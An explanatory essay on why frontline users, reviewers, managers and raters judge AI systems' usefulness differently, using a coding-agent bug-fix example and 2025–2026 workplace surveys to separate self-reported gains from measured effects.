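# Why users, managers and evaluators disagree about how useful an AI system is

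## Who judges whether an AI system is useful, and what can each of them see?

Organisations that pay for AI systems want to know whether the systems help, and several groups can judge this. Frontline users, who use a system to do their own work, can say how much it helped them. Their managers can say what the team got for the money. Recipients, who must read, review, correct or build on output that someone else produced with AI, can describe what they received. AI companies also hire raters, who score or compare outputs to help evaluate or train a model. These groups often disagree, partly because each sees a different part of the same work. Software development is a convenient field for studying these disagreements because programmers leave records of so much of their work.

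### One code change

Suppose a developer at an accounting-software company has to fix a bug that sometimes puts the wrong date on invoices sent to customers in other time zones. The developer hands the job to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can read files, edit code and run tests with little supervision. The agent works for fifteen minutes. The developer looks over the result, sends one correction, and lets the agent open a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that others can check before someone merges it into the product. The developer then clicks a thumbs-up button. The next morning, a colleague spends fifty minutes reviewing the change and approves it. At the end of the month, an engineering manager opens a dashboard, where the fix is one of several hundred merged pull requests.

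The developer knows the most about how the fix was made, because they wrote the request, saw the first attempt go wrong and know how much guidance the agent needed. If they use Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, they can also open a log of the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and redirect it midway, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. They know how long they spent prompting, waiting and checking, but they did not see the fifty minutes the colleague spent. They also cannot yet know whether the fix will work when the clocks change in spring.

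A favourable answer can also be good for the developer's career. Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Meta's head of personnel had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a firm counts AI use in performance evaluations, workers can inflate their use by repeating prompts or asking trivial questions. It also mentions that some workers fear that demonstrating what AI can do will threaten their jobs, which creates pressure in the other direction. It is therefore hard to guess from the incentives alone which way a given developer will bias the answer.

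The colleague who reviews the fix is a recipient, and works mostly from the changed lines, description and test results in the pull request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers rarely know exactly which lines an AI produced. Reviewers may also be unsure whether the person submitting the code understands it. How much more they can find out depends on where the developer ran the agent. By default, GitHub shows its cloud agent's sessions to anyone with access to the code, and each of the agent's commits (saved changes) links to the session log. A session on the developer's own machine stays private unless the developer shares it.

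Reviewing a change mainly takes attention. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), defines the "reviewability" of a change as the extent to which it comes with enough context, evidence, scope control and accountable human involvement for a reviewer to spend effort on it productively. A correct change can still lack reviewability. The invoice fix, for example, could be correct and still take most of an hour to approve, because nobody explained why the agent had changed the tax module. When explanation, checking and ownership are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and the paper calls this leftover work "reviewability debt".

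According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number. Someone else must approve it. A reviewer who does so gains only a shorter queue and avoids an argument with a colleague, but has their name on the approval if the fix fails later.

The manager sees many changes at once and very little of each. GitHub offers managers counts of active users, the share of the assistant's suggestions that developers accept, lines of code added and deleted, pull requests merged, and the median time to merge. That last figure would cover the night the invoice fix spent waiting as well as the fifty minutes of reading, with no way to tell them apart. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, counts the lines of code that users accept from it, and does not subtract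 lines they delete afterwards. If the reviewer had made the developer throw away half the fix, the accepted-lines figure would have stayed the same. (Anthropic also counts lines in merged pull requests, and describes those counts as deliberately conservative.)

Some dashboards also estimate the benefit. The one in Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* estimates productivity lift and annual value, using formulas whose inputs customers can change to match their own assumptions. The figures a manager sees therefore depend on those assumptions as well as on activity. The manager is responsible for the licence fees and for whether the team delivers, and a manager who argued for buying the tool has an interest in its success. Anthropic suggests using its contribution metrics to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment).

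GitHub invites users to choose a reason and leave a comment when they click thumbs-down, but not when they click thumbs-up. From a thumbs-up, the company therefore learns that a user was pleased, but not whether the code, the speed or the tidy summary pleased them. In this case, the user also gives the rating a day before anyone else reads the code. Companies differ in what they collect with a rating. Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going, and according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company receives only the rating unless the user agrees to a separate request to share the transcript.

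The AI company pays for the computing and risks losing the customer if the tool disappoints. Favourable ratings help it sell and can also influence what it builds. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI checks thumbs-up and thumbs-down data when it tests a new model on a small group of users, and it also used such data as a training signal in one 2025 update.

The AI company might show a hired rater a request like the developer's, two candidate fixes and a page of instructions, and ask which fix is better. Unlike the developer and the reviewer, the rater can compare two answers to the same request. But the rater does not have access to the codebase or customers of the developer's company, and will not hear what happened to the invoices. The job takes time and some concentration. Praising a fix brings no direct reward, but if the pay depends on speed, or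 on agreement with other raters, the rater has reason to prefer the answer that looks right at a glance. For harder material, a company can use expert graders, who have professional experience in the task they are judging. An expert grader might spot the daylight-saving problem, but would still be judging the fix outside the system it has to work in.

### Two meanings of "closest to the output"

A common instinct is to ask whoever is closest to the output. In the invoice example that could be two different people.

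The developer knows what the agent was asked to do, what it tried first and how much help it needed. Nobody else knows this unless they read the log. But other people may see more of the consequences of the agent's work, starting with the reviewer. Suppose the dates go wrong again in March, and an engineer on night duty, who neither requested nor reviewed the fix, has to work out what the code was meant to do. That engineer knows something about how useful the agent's work was that the developer does not, and so does the customer's bookkeeper, who has never heard of the agent.

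Sometimes one person is close in both senses, such as a developer who works alone, maintains the code for years and takes the night calls. The same is roughly true of anyone who uses AI to draft something for their own use. When work changes hands, different people are close in each sense, which is why Rahman and colleagues pay so much attention to who will own a change after it is merged.

Agents complicate the first kind of closeness. A developer who typed every line of code inevitably learned a lot about how it was made, but one who delegates the work to an agent and skims the result may know little more than the reviewer, even though a log that neither has opened contains a full record.

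### What counts as an effect

The developer's statement to the manager that the agent saved two hours on the invoice bug is a *self-report*, a person's own account of how much AI helped them. The developer knows roughly how long the job took with the agent, but to work out the time saved they must also estimate the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same work without the AI system or with a different one. Without the agent, the developer might have needed three hours, or might have asked the colleague who wrote the billing code and had the answer in twenty minutes.

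When someone fixes a bug with AI, nobody sees how the work would have gone without it, and the wording of a question changes which alternative people try to imagine. The evaluation group METR asked technical workers how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR explains that the two answers can differ because a second copy may add less than the first.

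A *measured effect* is the difference AI makes to an outcome, such as completion time, calculated from records of work done with and without it. If the team's date bugs took ninety minutes to fix on average with the agent and two hours without it, the measured effect would be a saving of half an hour per bug, provided the two sets of bugs were alike.

Most of the trouble comes from that proviso. A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. The team would have one if the developer gave the agent the easy date bugs and kept the hard ones. The manager's dashboard can have the same problem. GitHub calculates an "adoption multiplier" by dividing the average number of pull requests merged by more engaged Copilot users by the average for "passive" ones. In its example, 20 a month against 10 gives a multiplier of two. GitHub presents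 the figure as a measure of potential lift, but the multiplier would also be two if the more engaged users were already merging twice as many pull requests before Copilot arrived and it made no difference to either group.

A *randomised trial* deals with this by assigning the AI system to people or tasks at random. The team could toss a coin for each bug on its list, use the agent only on heads, and time every fix. With enough bugs, both groups would have about the same mix of hard and easy ones, so the team could reasonably attribute the difference in average time to the agent. The trial would still not capture anything the team did not record, such as the reviewer's fifty minutes.

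Even an accurate measure of the time saved doesn't show what that time was worth. A *speed gain* is how much less time a given set of tasks takes with AI. If the invoice fix took the developer one hour instead of three, the speed gain is two hours. A *value gain* is how much more worthwhile work is produced with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks are done. If the developer spends those two hours having the agent build a chart of invoice errors that nobody reads, the value gain is far smaller than one would expect from the time saved.

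METR (2026) shows how far the figures can diverge, using the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day produces four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the gain is 50% (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5).

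Both are speed gains, measured on different lists of tasks. Under METR's assumptions, the value gain falls between them. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. A bigger change in speed widens the range. In METR's example of a pull request that once took five hours and now takes one, the speed gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new tasks, while the value gain is 124%.

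METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick, and the unread chart would be one. The order of the three figures depends on people dividing their time to get the most value from it and knowing how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse in practice.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

Two kinds of disagreement recur in research on AI at work. The *manager–worker gap* is the difference between the benefits that managers report and those that frontline users report. The *estimate–measurement gap* is the difference between the benefit people say they got and the measured effect on the same work.

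Suppose the manager says the agent saves each developer six hours a week, and the developers say two. The manager–worker gap is four hours, but the survey answers alone don't establish which estimate is closer to the true saving. If a randomised trial found a saving of one hour, both estimates would be too high, and the manager's would be much further off. If it found seven, the manager would be nearly right and the developers would have missed most of the benefit.

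Managers and developers can also agree on an estimate that is wrong. Everyone in the company might say the AI system saves four hours when it saves none, which would leave no manager–worker gap but a large estimate–measurement gap. This could easily happen if the manager got the figure by asking the developers. Managers and developers can also differ without anyone being wrong, if the developers are thinking of their own hours and the manager is thinking of how many features the team shipped.

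Conversely, a trial finding that developers overestimate their own time savings does not show that managers judge better, because nobody in that trial asked managers.

Loose wording makes the two gaps easier to confuse. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) notes that in research on AI coding assistants, even "task completion time" can mean a direct measurement, a rating on a scale, a percentage estimate or a developer's interview comment. A manager's survey answer and a stopwatch reading can therefore appear under the same heading. To connect the two gaps, a study would need managers' estimates, frontline users' estimates and a measured effect, all for the same work.

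## How far apart are managers and frontline workers in surveys?

The gap between managers and frontline workers is very wide in some surveys from 2025 and 2026, narrow in others, and occasionally reversed. Much depends on what the pollsters asked and whose answers they counted. Some asked people how much time AI saved them, others how well their organisation was using AI, and others what AI had done to the firm's output. Executives and workers are describing the same thing only when the question is about the organisation or the firm, because answers about time saved describe each person's own work.

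Most of the surveys come from companies that sell advice, training or software to employers. The most widely quoted figures are from Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). Section coaches employees in using AI and sells employers a dashboard of their staff's proficiency, so it benefits when executives worry that staff are getting little out of AI. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) ends by urging chief executives to redesign work from end to end, the kind of project a consultancy like BCG helps with. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) describes a survey by Asana, which sells software for organising teams' work. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* describes a poll by Gallup, which also advises companies on management. A sponsor that sells a remedy for the gap has a reason to publicise a wide one, though this doesn't make any particular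 figure wrong.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) are economists with nothing of this kind to sell. For *Firm Data on AI*, they used panels of executives that three central banks and an Australian university already run for economic research.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Subject of the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section | September–November 2025 | 5,000 knowledge workers at firms with 1,000 or more staff in the US, UK and Canada | Time AI saves me |
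| BCG | Published June 2026 | 11,749 people in 14 markets, of whom 8,989 count towards the time figures | Time AI saves me |
| Gallup | 4–19 February 2026 | 23,717 US employees | AI's effect on my productivity |
| Asana | 31 July–12 August 2026 | 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers in Australia | How well my organisation uses AI |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and about 3,000 US employees | AI's effect on the firm's sales per employee |

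### Time saved by the person answering

Section asked people how much time AI saved them each week. The survey ran from 26 September to 3 November 2025, according to EMARKETER's *AI Doesn't Offer Substantial Time Savings for the Majority of Employees* (2026). Across all job levels, 24% said AI saved them no time, 44% said it saved them some time but less than four hours, and 14% said it saved them more than eight hours. The Wall Street Journal broke the results down by level. Over 40% of executives said they saved more than eight hours, while two-thirds of non-managers said they saved less than two, according to OODA Loop's *CEOs Say AI Is Making Work More Efficient*, a summary of the Journal's article. Other outlets repeated these two figures most.

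Those two numbers make the gap hard to judge because each group has its own cut-off. Landymore's *Workers Say AI Is Useless* gives figures that can be compared directly, and the gap is still very wide. Among executives, 2% saved no time and 19% saved more than twelve hours. Among non-managers, 40% saved no time and 2% saved more than twelve hours.

However, each person was describing their own week. In the invoice example, this would be like asking the developer how much time the agent saves on code and the manager how much time a chatbot saves on email. Their answers could differ and both be right. An executive who truthfully reports saving ten hours hasn't said whether anyone else saves any, so these answers don't show that the bosses are "oblivious", as the headline on Landymore's article calls them.

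BCG found a narrower gap. In its survey, 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees reported saving at least eight hours a week. BCG defines frontline employees as white-collar staff with no managerial responsibilities, so they should resemble Section's non-managers. But BCG counted only people who use AI daily or several times a week, and it dropped outliers.

That restriction matters because people who rarely use AI can't save much time with it, and they are more common lower down the hierarchy. Section found that 25% of all staff never used AI for work, against 2% of the C-suite (chief executives and other top officers). Nearly the same shares, 24% and 2%, reported saving no time. Many of the non-managers who reported no saving may therefore be people who don't use AI, whom BCG's filter would have removed, rather than people who use it and find it useless.

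Filtering for regular users probably narrowed the gap in BCG's survey. In the full sample, 93% of leaders and 74% of frontline employees were regular users. If everyone else saved less than eight hours, about 56% of all leaders (0.93 × 60%) and 31% of all frontline employees (0.74 × 42%) saved at least eight. The gap would grow from 18 percentage points to roughly 25. The equivalent gap in Section's survey was probably at least 26 points, since over 40% of executives saved more than eight hours and non-managers presumably did so less often than the 14% for all staff. The filter could therefore account for much of the percentage-point difference between the surveys at that cut-off.

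It does not explain why large savings were so much more common in BCG's survey. Even the adjusted 31% for frontline employees is more than double Section's 14% for staff at every level. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because AI use was growing fast. In the June 2026 edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report*, which covers 5,026 US workers, 67% used AI at least weekly, up from 55% the previous October. BCG also polled in India and the Middle East, where more than 90% of frontline employees were regular users.

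BCG's respondents elsewhere also seem to have been unusually keen on AI. At least 62% of frontline employees were regular users in every market it surveyed. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports frequent use among only 26% of US individual contributors, who manage nobody, in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup polls all kinds of employees, including service workers who seldom sit at a desk, so a lower figure is to be expected, but the difference is large.

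Neither Section nor BCG prints the wording of its question beside the results, so it is unclear whether people subtracted the time they spent checking and correcting the AI's output. Foxit, which sells PDF software, tried to account for that time in its own survey. According to TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers*, Foxit put the net saving at almost the same level for both groups, 16 minutes a week for executives and 14 for workers. Yet 89% of the executives and 79% of the workers agreed that AI was improving productivity.

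Gallup asked for a rating instead of hours. Kemp reports that, among employees who used AI at least a few times a year, 21% of leaders and 13% of individual contributors said it had an "extremely positive" effect on their productivity, a gap of eight points. Section's press release *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren't Using AI to Drive Business Value* gives a gap of 37 points on a similar-sounding question, with 42% of the C-suite and 5% of individual contributors saying AI had had a transformative impact on their work. "Transformative" is a different standard from "extremely positive", and Gallup's comparison leaves out people who never use AI.

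Yotzov and colleagues give another reason to be careful with Section's figures for executives. The executives they surveyed used AI for an average of only about 1.5 hours a week, and just 7% used it for more than five. To save eight hours with five hours of use, an executive would have to do thirteen hours' work in those five. Executives at the large firms Section surveyed may well use AI more, but it is difficult to see how 40% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed could have reported saving that much time.

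### Ratings of the organisation

Asana asked executives and workers about their organisations' "AI execution", meaning how well an organisation uses AI and gets measurable results from it. Executives gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100, and workers gave 58.2. The gap was 11.6 points in organisations with 10 to 999 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones, according to Human Resources Director. Executives were also 19 percentage points more likely than workers to say that AI had increased revenue, although many workers would have no way of knowing whether it had.

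These scores are people's opinions. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*, explains that Asana sampled executives and workers independently rather than matching executives with their own staff, so the two groups were scoring different sets of organisations. Chance differences between those sets could account for a few points, but 17 points would be a lot to attribute to chance.

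Sixty-one per cent of the executives said that leadership had full visibility into day-to-day AI use, but only 36% of workers agreed. However, according to Lagonsin, 72% of the executives also said that staff used AI tools the organisation had not formally approved, compared with about half of workers. Some executives must therefore have claimed full visibility while also believing that their staff were using unapproved tools.

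SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees on AI* reports that in a survey by Section, 80% of the C-suite said their company had AI tools with clear access and processes, compared with 32% of individual contributors. Two-thirds of the C-suite said there was a formal AI strategy, compared with 20% of individual contributors. The gap remained in June, when Section found that 57% of the C-suite and 18% of individual contributors said AI was widely integrated into workflows.

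Respondents may not all have been answering the same question. The 80% and 32% for access to tools are 48 points apart, and Section's press release appears to use the same answers when it describes individual contributors as "48% less likely to have access to AI tools". SmarterX treats the gap as a disagreement about the company, while the press release treats it as a difference in what people have been given. If executives have tools that their staff lack, both groups may be describing their own situation accurately, even though the question was nominally about the company.

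The answers a survey offers can matter as much as the question. In Section's January edition, 68% of individual contributors felt anxious about AI and 32% felt excited. In the June edition, 22% felt anxious or overwhelmed and 30% felt excited. The January figures add up to 100%, so people probably had to choose one or the other, whereas in June about half chose neither. Anxiety may therefore not have fallen as much as the figures suggest.

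### The effect on the firm's output

Executives are much less enthusiastic when the question is about sales. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business over the past three years". Eighty-nine per cent said it had made no difference (91% in the US and Germany, 89% in the UK and 79% in Australia). About 69% of the firms used AI, so even if every reported effect came from those firms, only about one in six of their executives had noticed any.

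Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. The categories are fairly coarse, so an executive who thought AI had added half a percent might reasonably have answered "no impact".

An executive could report both that AI saves them eight hours a week and that it has had no effect on sales per employee. Sales per employee rise only if the saved time leads to more sales, or to the same sales with fewer people. As a measure of value gained, it misses any improvement that customers haven't yet paid for. In BCG's survey, 58% of frontline employees and 36% of leaders said they did not put the saved time into more strategic work, which suggests that a good deal of it goes on other things.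 Similarly, Australian executives surveyed by Asana could rate their organisations 75 out of 100 for using AI well while most Australian executives in the other survey saw no change in sales per employee.

Even executives seem to report larger gains when surveys ask about "productivity" instead of sales. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, they credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone. US executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported a 0.24% gain in sales per employee over three years.

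The samples differ, so wording may not be the whole explanation. But Baslandze and colleagues found a similar difference within their own survey. They also calculated productivity gains from the changes in revenue and employment due to AI. For 2025, these gains were about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance, and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They think the most likely explanation is that revenue does not yet reflect real improvements. Another possibility is that the word "productivity" makes people think of how fast the work goes.

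Atlassian's *The AI Collaboration Index* (2025) surveyed 180 executives at Fortune 1000 companies and 12,000 knowledge workers, and the workers were far more positive. Ninety-six per cent of the executives said AI had not delivered a meaningful return on investment, while the workers said it made them 33% more productive. Atlassian sells software that helps teams collaborate, and it emphasises that AI is not yet helping them do so. The two groups were again answering different questions, since workers can finish tasks faster without the company earning back what it spent.

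The fairest comparison comes from Yotzov and colleagues, who also put their questions to about 3,000 US employees in December 2025. The employees' answers implied that AI had raised sales per worker at their firms by 0.49% over three years, twice the 0.24% from US executives. About one respondent in ten moving from "no impact" to a small gain would produce a difference of this size. However, the printed wordings differed slightly: employees read "sales per worker (productivity)", and the word in brackets may have led some of them to think about their own work rather than their employer's sales.

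In the same survey, the order reversed for expectations about the next three years. US executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 2.3%, and employees expected 0.9%. Executives also expected it to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2%, while employees expected an increase of about 0.5%. Zillman (2026) reports in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* that Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists who ran the survey, suspects the executives are closer to the truth. Forecasts by executives in these panels of their own firms' sales and employment have tended to move with what happened a year later, but those forecasts were not about AI. Zillman also points out that the executives and employees did not necessarily work for the same firms, so even this survey does not compare managers' answers with those of their own teams.

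## Why do managers and frontline workers report different benefits?

None of these surveys compared managers with their own teams, so the explanation for the manager–worker gap has to come from elsewhere. Managers and workers may do different work. Frontline users may do checking that managers never see, or say what they think their managers want to hear. Managers may generalise from their own use of AI, and both groups may have something to gain from their answers. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they don't all apply to the same survey questions. For example, staff exaggerating to their boss might explain why the boss rates the organisation highly, but not why the boss claims to personally save eight hours a week.

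### Different work

Managers and frontline workers can report different benefits without either being wrong. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time people spend writing. A manager who writes for 20 hours a week saves 6 hours, and a frontline employee who writes for 6 hours saves 1.8. They report different time savings, but they would give the same answer if asked how much faster AI makes their writing.

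If this explains the gap, managers and workers who do similar tasks should report similar savings. No survey has tested that directly, but there is good reason to think savings depend on the task. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Gallup also found that employees who use AI for a wider range of purposes are more likely to say it improves their productivity. The causation could run either way, since people who find AI useful will probably try it on more things.

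It is less clear that managers have the more suitable tasks. Executives tend to spend a lot of time in meetings, and most of Gallup's frequent users saw no change in collaboration. Over 40% of the executives in Section's survey claimed to save more than eight hours a week. If AI cut writing time by 30%, an executive would need to write for about 27 hours a week to save eight. If it cut writing time by 50%, 16 hours would be enough, which is easier to believe. Different work could therefore produce a gap as large as Section's, but probably only if executives also save more time on each hour of work.

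Executives may report larger benefits partly because they use better tools. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* suggests that daily users are more likely to pay for the best models, while others make do with the basic assistant that comes with their email account. Executives may also be comparing AI with a different alternative. An executive who asks a chatbot to summarise a long report might previously have asked an analyst, in which case much of the time saved is the analyst's.

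### Checking and correcting

Someone has to check an AI system's draft before anyone can rely on it. If a draft saves a frontline worker two hours of writing but takes an hour to correct, the worker may report saving one hour, while a manager who sees only how quickly the draft arrived may assume the worker saved two. If this explains the gap between their reports, the gap should shrink when both groups subtract correction time.

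The best-known estimate of that time comes from Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. *Beyond Productivity*, published in January 2026, estimates it at about 37% of the time AI saves. The estimate is based on an online survey that Hanover Research carried out in November 2025. The 3,200 respondents worked full-time at organisations with at least 150 employees and $100 million in annual revenue, and all of them used AI or encountered it in their daily work. Half were "leaders", meaning directors and above, and half were "employees", who included managers below director level.

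Workday asked people how much time AI saved them each week on their own tasks and how long they spent "clarifying, correcting, or rewriting low-quality AI outputs received from others". It took the midpoint of each range people chose, added up the midpoints for each question, and divided the total time lost by the total time saved.

The 37% covers only the time people spend on AI output "received from others", and leaves out the time they spend checking output they generated themselves. But the Workday (2026) press release mentions "double-checking outputs from generic tools", which most readers would take to mean users checking their own output.

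The Workday study is reasonable evidence that AI output creates correction work, but it doesn't show that frontline users do more of this work than managers, because it gives no separate figures for the time leaders and employees lose to it. Executives may well lose time to it too. In the Foxit survey, which tried to subtract the time spent checking, executives and workers had almost the same small net time saving.

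Workday's figures also look too small to explain the widest gaps. It estimates that a "highly engaged" employee loses 1.5 weeks a year to fixing AI output, or about an hour and a quarter a week over 48 working weeks. The gap between an executive who saves more than eight hours a week and an employee who saves less than two is over six hours.

Users' own checking would add to that, though Workday's evidence on it is hard to interpret. Its report describes a group it calls "Low-Return Optimists", who are keen on AI but spend a lot of time fixing its output. In one place, the report says that 77% of them check AI work more rigorously than human work, and in another that 77% check it with "the same or more rigor". The second version could include many people who do no extra checking.

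Managers can also create correction work for their staff. Platformer cites a finding that at least 16% of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't much use, comes from managers. When a manager saves an hour by sending out an unchecked AI draft, a subordinate may have to spend an extra hour correcting it. If both reported the effect on their own time accurately, their reports would differ by two hours, even though the organisation had saved no time.

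### What staff tell their managers

Much of what managers know about their team's use of AI comes from the team. If staff exaggerate the benefits, a manager can repeat the exaggeration in good faith. The developer in the invoice example might tell the manager that the agent saved two hours, then give a pollster a lower figure.

Employers have given staff reasons to exaggerate how much AI helps them. Zillman reports that some reward AI use with cash bonuses or branded merchandise, while others track it and consider enthusiasm for AI in performance reviews. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them and felt pressure to use it even when it slowed them down. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) described research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills because they feared losing their jobs.

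Other surveys have also measured this pretence. In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 full-time US professionals, one in six said they sometimes pretended to use AI, according to HR Dive. One in five felt pressure to use it in situations they were unsure about. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 US workers by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new tools. In that survey, 28.3% had pretended to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in WalkMe's earlier survey. Half had spent longer on a task with AI than it would have taken by hand.

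Pretending to use AI is different from inflating its benefits, although a person who does one may be tempted to do the other. Poll respondents' admissions that they pretended also don't document a case of staff gaming a company's usage target, which Gong and colleagues warned workers could do by repeating prompts.

Staff also have reasons to hide AI's help. Euronews (2026) reports a survey in which 39% of workers had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning the AI, and 30% had accepted praise for work that AI had largely produced. An experiment by Atlassian suggests a possible reason. The company asked 961 US knowledge workers to judge identical pieces of writing, and told only some of them that AI had helped. Those who were told rated the writer as lazier and less principled, and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer.

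A worker who admits to saving time may also get more work. In a WalkMe survey covered by CIO Dive, more than half of workers said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time.

A manager could therefore think that AI helps the whole team when several people are only pretending to use it, and fail to realise that AI wrote most of the team's best report. Nobody has measured which mistake is more common. If exaggeration is more common, it could help explain why executives rate their organisations' use of AI more highly than workers do, but it can't explain the hours that executives say AI saves them personally.

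### Managers' own use of AI

KJ Kusch of WalkMe told the news outlet Channel Dive, "The higher you go in a company, the more they believe in AI." Managers' own experience could cause this in two opposite ways. They might use AI so little that they know it mainly from demonstrations and sales pitches. Or they might use it a lot, on tasks it does well, and assume that everyone else's work is similar.

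Research by Yotzov and colleagues, including the economist Nicholas Bloom, supports the idea that managers use AI little. Zillman reports that 28% of the executives they surveyed never used AI at work. US executives averaged 1.7 hours of use a week and employees averaged 1.8, but this difference of six minutes is too small to explain much about why the two groups report different benefits.

The low figure for executives is harder to explain, because executives reported large savings to Section. Section polled only large firms, which Yotzov and colleagues found were more likely to use AI, but firm size probably doesn't account for all of the difference.

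Some people who answer commercial surveys as executives may not be executives. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys aimed at groups such as senior executives can attract many impostors, and cite research that put the share as high as 80%. Their US panel is unpaid, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verify members' identities. This isn't evidence that Section's respondents lied about their jobs, but a survey that pays respondents and doesn't check their job titles could easily give a misleading picture of executives.

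The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were light users of AI. US executives reported a smaller effect on sales per employee over the previous three years than US employees did, and were more optimistic than employees only about the next three years. Inexperience could explain the executives' forecasts, but if it makes them overrate AI, they should have reported large past benefits too.

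Bloom says the forecasts may differ because employees know best and their bosses "have drunk the Kool Aid", but leans towards another explanation, that employees "probably don't see the full picture". Zillman recounts Bloom's story of an executive who, on hearing employees discuss how AI could make their work more efficient, wondered whether to get rid of an employee or reshape the whole division. A frontline user can gain from AI mostly by doing the same job faster, while an executive can also change or abolish the job. The two could therefore agree about how well AI performs a task and still make different forecasts for the firm.

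Platformer, by contrast, suggests that executives may be producing large amounts of material with AI and mistaking it for progress, much as people can misjudge how much a tool speeds up their own work. This would fit executives who use AI heavily, but it is hard to reconcile with executives' average use of 1.7 hours a week.

### Budgets and jobs

Managers who approved spending on AI have a reason to say it worked, and workers who think it may replace them have a reason to say it didn't. If these motives explain why their reports differ, managers should be most positive about the benefits that would justify the spending, and workers should be most negative where their jobs are at risk.

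Executives are often willing to say that AI hasn't paid off. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said it had made no difference to sales per employee. Platformer cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives in which 56% said their companies were getting nothing out of AI, and only 12% said it had both raised revenue and cut costs. Executives determined to defend their budgets would presumably have answered differently. But these surveys don't show what executives tell their boards or staff, when they have more at stake.

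Workers' fears have some basis. Baslandze and colleagues found little evidence that AI would soon reduce total employment, but executives at larger companies expected it to reduce their workforces. In an April 2026 survey of 1,500 full-time US employees by GCheck, a background-check company, 45% said they raised concerns about AI's risks more strongly than they personally believed, and 43% thought most of their co-workers were exaggerating their AI skills. Fear therefore seems to lead workers to exaggerate both AI's risks and their own skill with it.

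The stakes could also change how much people really benefit. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who studies AI and labour, told Platformer that for workers "the upside is murky", while the risks are clear. She wouldn't be surprised if differences in enthusiasm led to differences in productivity. A manager who enjoys experimenting with AI may find more uses for it than an employee who suspects they are training their replacement. In that case, their different reports would reflect a real difference in benefits.

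Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh makes a similar argument about whole companies in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Ma and colleagues combined millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor with US public companies' financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. They found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Firms where employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive, but management's optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

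Ma concludes that anti-AI feeling lowers productivity, and that companies which cite AI as the reason for layoffs therefore undermine their own investment in it. Resentful or frightened staff might indeed put little effort into learning a new tool. But the correlation would also appear if AI systems that work well made firms more productive and employees liked AI more as a result.

An analysis of more than 500,000 Glassdoor reviews by the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute, a research and benchmarking organisation, gives some support to this alternative. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative at companies where leaders' talk about AI had outpaced its implementation, compared with 7.2% at companies that were stronger on execution than on talk. Employees may simply be describing how well AI works at their firm.

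Good management could also make employees both more productive and more positive about AI. In the same analysis, employees who wrote negatively about AI rated their senior leaders 2.04 out of 5 on average, while those who wrote positively rated them 3.34, according to HR Dive. The difference was larger than for pay, work-life balance or culture. Badly run companies might be unproductive and also annoy their staff by introducing AI clumsily, which would produce the correlation Ma found even if employees' feelings about AI had no effect on their output. A fall in sales could also produce it, by reducing revenue per employee and leading to layoffs that people blame on AI.

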